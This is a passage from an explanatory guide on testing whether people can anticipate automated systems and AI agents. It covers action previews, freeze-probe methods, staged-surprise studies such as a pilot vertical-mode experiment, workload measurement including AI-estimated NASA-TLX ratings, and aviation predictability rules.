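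The remaining option is to show the effects of an action before it becomes final. For code, this is a list of the exact lines that will change. For the clinic, it would be the text message itself, the 40 names and the new calendar. The agent does the work on a copy, and ordinary software then applies exactly what the user approved. The action can't differ from the preview, as it can from a plan, because the agent makes no more choices after the user approves.

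A preview also suits how people already work, since many skim the plan and read the result. For the whole currency task, a preview would have listed one transaction when the user had asked for two. That omission is much easier to spot than a badly divided step, but the user would still need a way to add the missing transaction.

However, previews come late and show only what will happen soon. By the time the manager sees the finished calendar, the agent may have spent an hour on the wrong week. Some effects, such as how a patient will reply, can't be previewed. The manager may also skim a preview of 40 appointments, so the software might put unusual ones first, such as one three weeks later than the rest.

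## Testing whether people can anticipate the system

The most direct way to find out whether people can anticipate a system is to pause it, ask them what it will do next, and compare their answers with what it does. Researchers call these questions probes. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, for example, freezes a simulator at random moments and asks operators about anything from basic facts to future states. Someone who is testing a projection can concentrate on the questions about the future:

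1. Choose the predictions that matter, such as whether the hospital cart could move while a nurse is reaching in.
2. Build two versions of the interface that differ only in the projection.
3. Train everyone equally, and have half the participants start with each version.
4. Pause the task at moments that participants can't foresee, and hide the screen. With the screen visible, people can simply read the answer off the projection.
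5. Ask what the system will do next, when, and how sure they are.
6. Run the system forward from that moment without any further input, and score the answers against what it does.
7. Compare the two versions separately for each type of situation.

A test should score predictions of the action and its timing separately. Suppose the cart will drive off in 12 seconds. A nurse who answers "in about ten seconds" is close enough, but one who answers "in a minute" has predicted the right action and might still have a hand in the drawer when the cart moves. The acceptable error in timing depends on the task.

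Some systems don't do the same thing every time. If an AI agent restarts from the same moment 100 times and texts the patients in 70 runs but phones them in 30, even someone who knows these odds can expect to predict its choice correctly only 70 percent of the time. Charles Billings, in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), distinguishes the awareness people have from the best they could attain with the information available. If people fall well short of the attainable level, the display or the training needs improvement, but if that level is itself too low, they need information that the display doesn't give them. An assessor can estimate the attainable level by giving an expert the same screen and unlimited time.

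Researchers disagree about how much the pauses disturb people. In the same volume, Michael Vidulich calls the technique "exceedingly intrusive" and points out that it takes many stops to cover all the questions. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies that did not find it intrusive. An assessor can check by including some sessions without pauses and comparing how well people do the task with and without them.

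### Why ratings are no substitute

Asking people whether they *feel* able to predict a system is much easier than testing whether they can. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), 30 people drove a simulated car alongside an automated one and rated the statement "I could anticipate what AV was going to do next". Their ratings can't show whether they anticipated the automated car's actions correctly.

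In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 participants saw how a program classified the mood of short sentences, then predicted its decisions and rated how predictable it seemed. The correlation between the ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05. When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted it less accurately but felt no less able to predict it. Heatmap explanations made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did, but did not improve predictions.

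Trust was an even worse guide, since people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately in an analysis that accounted for other factors. The same analysis found a moderate positive link between how predictable people felt the program was and how accurately they predicted it, so ratings of predictability have some value. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of each sentence's mood, which made the program feel familiar. People may be similarly overconfident about a car that drives roughly as they would.

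People with a wrong mental model of a system can still predict its behavior correctly if the test is too easy. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted it correctly 97.5 percent of the time, but 8 percent of participants scored at least 80 percent with a model that matched it poorly or not at all. A test should therefore include situations where the right model and a likely wrong one lead to different predictions. For example, AeroSafety World reports that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the stored flight plan. An assessor could test for this assumption by using a mode that takes its target from elsewhere and setting that target to differ from the altitude in the flight plan.

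### Staging a surprise

A probe that asks people what will happen next unavoidably prompts them to think about it. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson, also writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, recommend staging events that call for a clear action from anyone who is aware of them.

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) used the mistake that probably caused the Strasbourg crash to test whether pilots could anticipate the automation. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator. The researchers said they were studying a head-up display, which shows flight information on glass in front of the window, and wanted to know when pilots would see the runway and take over from the autopilot.

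The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, the experimenter, acting as co-pilot, selected a descent of 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees. The selector panel showed "-32" for both, with different letters beside it to indicate the mode.

| Pilots | What they did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Noticed immediately and asked for the right mode |
| 1 | Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet |
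| 6 | Took manual control about 500 feet above the ground |
| 4 | Did not act before the aircraft hit the ground |

Ten of the 12 pilots therefore did not detect the problem before the aircraft was well below its intended path. A pilot descending at 3,200 feet per minute has about nine seconds left at 500 feet, which Johnson and Pritchett considered too little time to avoid hitting the ground.

All the pilots commented on the descent rate, but many hesitated because they were confused or thought the selected angle required such a steep descent. Some asked for speed brakes. Only one recognised that the mode was wrong before the simulation ended. These pilots would probably have scored well on a probe about their current descent rate, but a probe about its cause, or about their height in 30 seconds, might have exposed the problem.

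Most of the pilots who acted late did so soon after a radar altitude reading appeared at 500 feet, but only one mentioned it afterwards as a cue, so interviews alone would also have missed this pattern. Pritchett and colleagues add that pilots' reactions in the simulator often differed from what they later said they would do.

The failure rate doesn't apply to trained crews on the real aircraft. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, the angle mode was new to them, and they had no real co-pilot to catch the mistake. The study also tested only one set of displays, so it can't show whether a projected path would have helped.

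A designer could find out whether a projection helps by repeating the test with and without one. But each pilot can be surprised in this way only once, so each version needs its own group. Suppose 10 of 12 pilots fail without the projection and 5 of 12 fail with it. If the projection made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 9 percent of the time. With 24 pilots in each group and the same failure rates, it would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

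Staged events can also make people look less aware than they are. In a study by Midkiff and Hansman that Pritchett and colleagues describe, airline crews about to land overheard radio calls suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. Crews often asked the controller or each other about it instead of breaking off the landing. They had apparently noticed the danger but didn't trust the information enough to act on it. An assessor should record such weak responses separately and ask about them afterwards.

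### Which situations to include

Tests for the hospital cart, in a mock-up where nobody can get hurt, could include five kinds of trial:

| Trial | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action | The cart arrives and parks | Whether the projection helps in ordinary work or only adds reading |
| Rare mode change | The cart locks after waiting for a minute | Whether the nurse's user model includes the mode |
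| Wrong projection | The screen predicts that the cart will stay still, but it moves off | Whether the nurse checks the projection against the cart |
| Interruption | The nurse leaves for two minutes and returns to find the cart in a different mode | Whether the nurse can catch up |
| High workload | The nurse has to answer calls while using the cart | Whether the nurse still uses the projection when busy |

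An overall score can hide failures in the rare trials. If the cart carries on as before in 19 of 20 trials, a nurse who always predicts "no change" will score 95 percent. If every projection in the test is correct, a nurse who copies the screen will score as well as one who understands the cart. But if many projections are wrong, participants will learn to distrust them more than they would at work. It is better to include only a few wrong projections, place them late and recruit enough people to compare the results.

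The high-workload trials matter because awareness can drop when people are busy. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload increased among people operating uncrewed vehicles. Pilots in NASA's tests also tended to forget their projected path when they got busy, so a test in calm conditions could overestimate how useful the projection is.

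### Measuring the cost

The simplest measure of effort is response time, such as the time from when a boat announces a turn until its supervisor decides whether to intervene. But response time doesn't reflect the extra effort some people make to keep up their speed.

A second task can reveal some of this effort. The assessor might ask people to press a button whenever they hear a tone, and count the tones they miss. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second task can add to the workload. A listening task may also miss some of a display's visual demands.

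The NASA-TLX adds people's own impression of the workload. Because people give their ratings afterwards, a few frantic seconds may hardly affect the rating of a ten-minute session. There is no universal score above which workload is too high, so the ratings are mainly useful for comparing versions.

Here are some made-up results for the boat's display:

| Measure | Without the projection | With the projection |
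|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60% | 80% |
| Average time to decide | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Tones noticed in the second task | 90% | 85% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 42 | 42 |

The projection adds four seconds to each decision, which an assessor using only the NASA-TLX would miss. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how long the supervisor has.

Suppose decision times follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 seconds without the projection and 3 seconds with it, and slower decisions are as accurate as faster ones. The chance of a correct prediction in time is then the accuracy multiplied by the share of decisions finished in time. With 10 seconds available and no projection, people finish 84 percent of decisions, so the chance is 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent.

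| Time available | Correct in time, without the projection | Correct in time, with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 20% |
| 12 seconds | 59% | 40% |
| 14 seconds | 60% | 60% |
| 20 seconds | 60% | 80% |

The projection therefore helps only if the supervisor has more than about 14 seconds to decide. Suppose the supervisor needs 4 seconds to send a command and the boat needs 6 seconds to respond. If the boat announces its turn 30 seconds ahead, the supervisor has 20 seconds to decide and the projection helps. With only 20 seconds' notice, 10 remain and the projection does harm. The designer could then have the boat announce turns earlier, although predictions tend to be less accurate further ahead, or make the projection quicker to read.

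### Estimating workload with simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Kuo and colleagues tested whether AI agents could estimate the NASA-TLX ratings in advance. They recruited 162 people and gave each one of three kinds of task: drafting emails, shopping on a website, or solving a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version, a more complex version and a poorly presented one, such as one with a cluttered document. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the workload of the same tasks.

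The researchers tried four sets of instructions. The estimates came closest to people's ratings when the agent imagined itself as a human and carried out the task before rating it. The correlation was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.83. These are the average ratings from people and from agents with those instructions, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Who rated it | Ordinary | More complex | Poor presentation |
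|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| | Agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| | Agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| | Agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents correctly rated both harder versions as more demanding than the ordinary one in every task. But on the website, people found the poor presentation more demanding than the extra complexity, and the agents estimated the opposite. One likely reason is that the agents overlooked a change that hid product names until the user pointed at them. The agents also reversed people's order for the emails, although the difference in people's ratings there was not significant. Both reversals occurred with all four sets of instructions, and the email reversal also occurred with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5.

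The correlation of 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated it across the six NASA-TLX ratings as well as across versions of the task. An agent could therefore improve its score somewhat just by rating chatting as low in physical effort. Designers usually want to know which of two displays is more demanding, and the agents were unreliable at comparing two different changes. Kuo and colleagues intend the method for improving early designs, not for replacing tests with people. None of their tasks involved supervising automation, so the method's accuracy for projections is unknown.

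### What aviation rules require

Predictability is a legal requirement for large airliners. The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1302 (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*) requires the behaviour of cockpit equipment to be "predictable and unambiguous" where it matters to the crew's tasks. The equipment must also let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. A working group had recommended more explicit design requirements because equipment features can contribute to crew errors (Federal Register, 2013). The European rule in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* uses the same wording about predictability.

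The accompanying guidance, FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), is not mandatory, but it describes one acceptable way to comply. It recommends that displays of automated systems give feedback on:

- what the crew has entered
- what the system is doing now
- what it is trying to achieve
- what it is going to do next
- when it changes from one state to another

These items address much the same topics as the questions Wiener heard from pilots in the 1980s. The guidance also covers Norman's 747 example, since an automated system must inform the crew when it nears its operating limit.

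Manufacturers can show that they comply by comparing the design with an approved one, describing it, analysing it, or trying it out in evaluations and tests. The analysis could include formal checks of the interface. Evaluations can use mock-ups or unfinished equipment, but tests require equipment that conforms to the final design, and an FAA official attends them. The FAA expects closer scrutiny of designs that are new, complex or closely connected to other systems. Analysis alone is not enough for a new way of managing what the displays show, so the manufacturer should also try it with crews in a simulator or in flight.

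The regulation sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of mode changes that pilots must predict correctly. The manufacturer proposes the scenarios and methods, and the FAA decides whether to accept them. This flexibility makes sense for equipment as different as a map and an autopilot, but it makes the test's difficulty depend largely on the choice of scenarios. A manufacturer that tested only normal approaches, like the first three in Johnson and Pritchett's study, would have missed the problem that appeared on the fourth.
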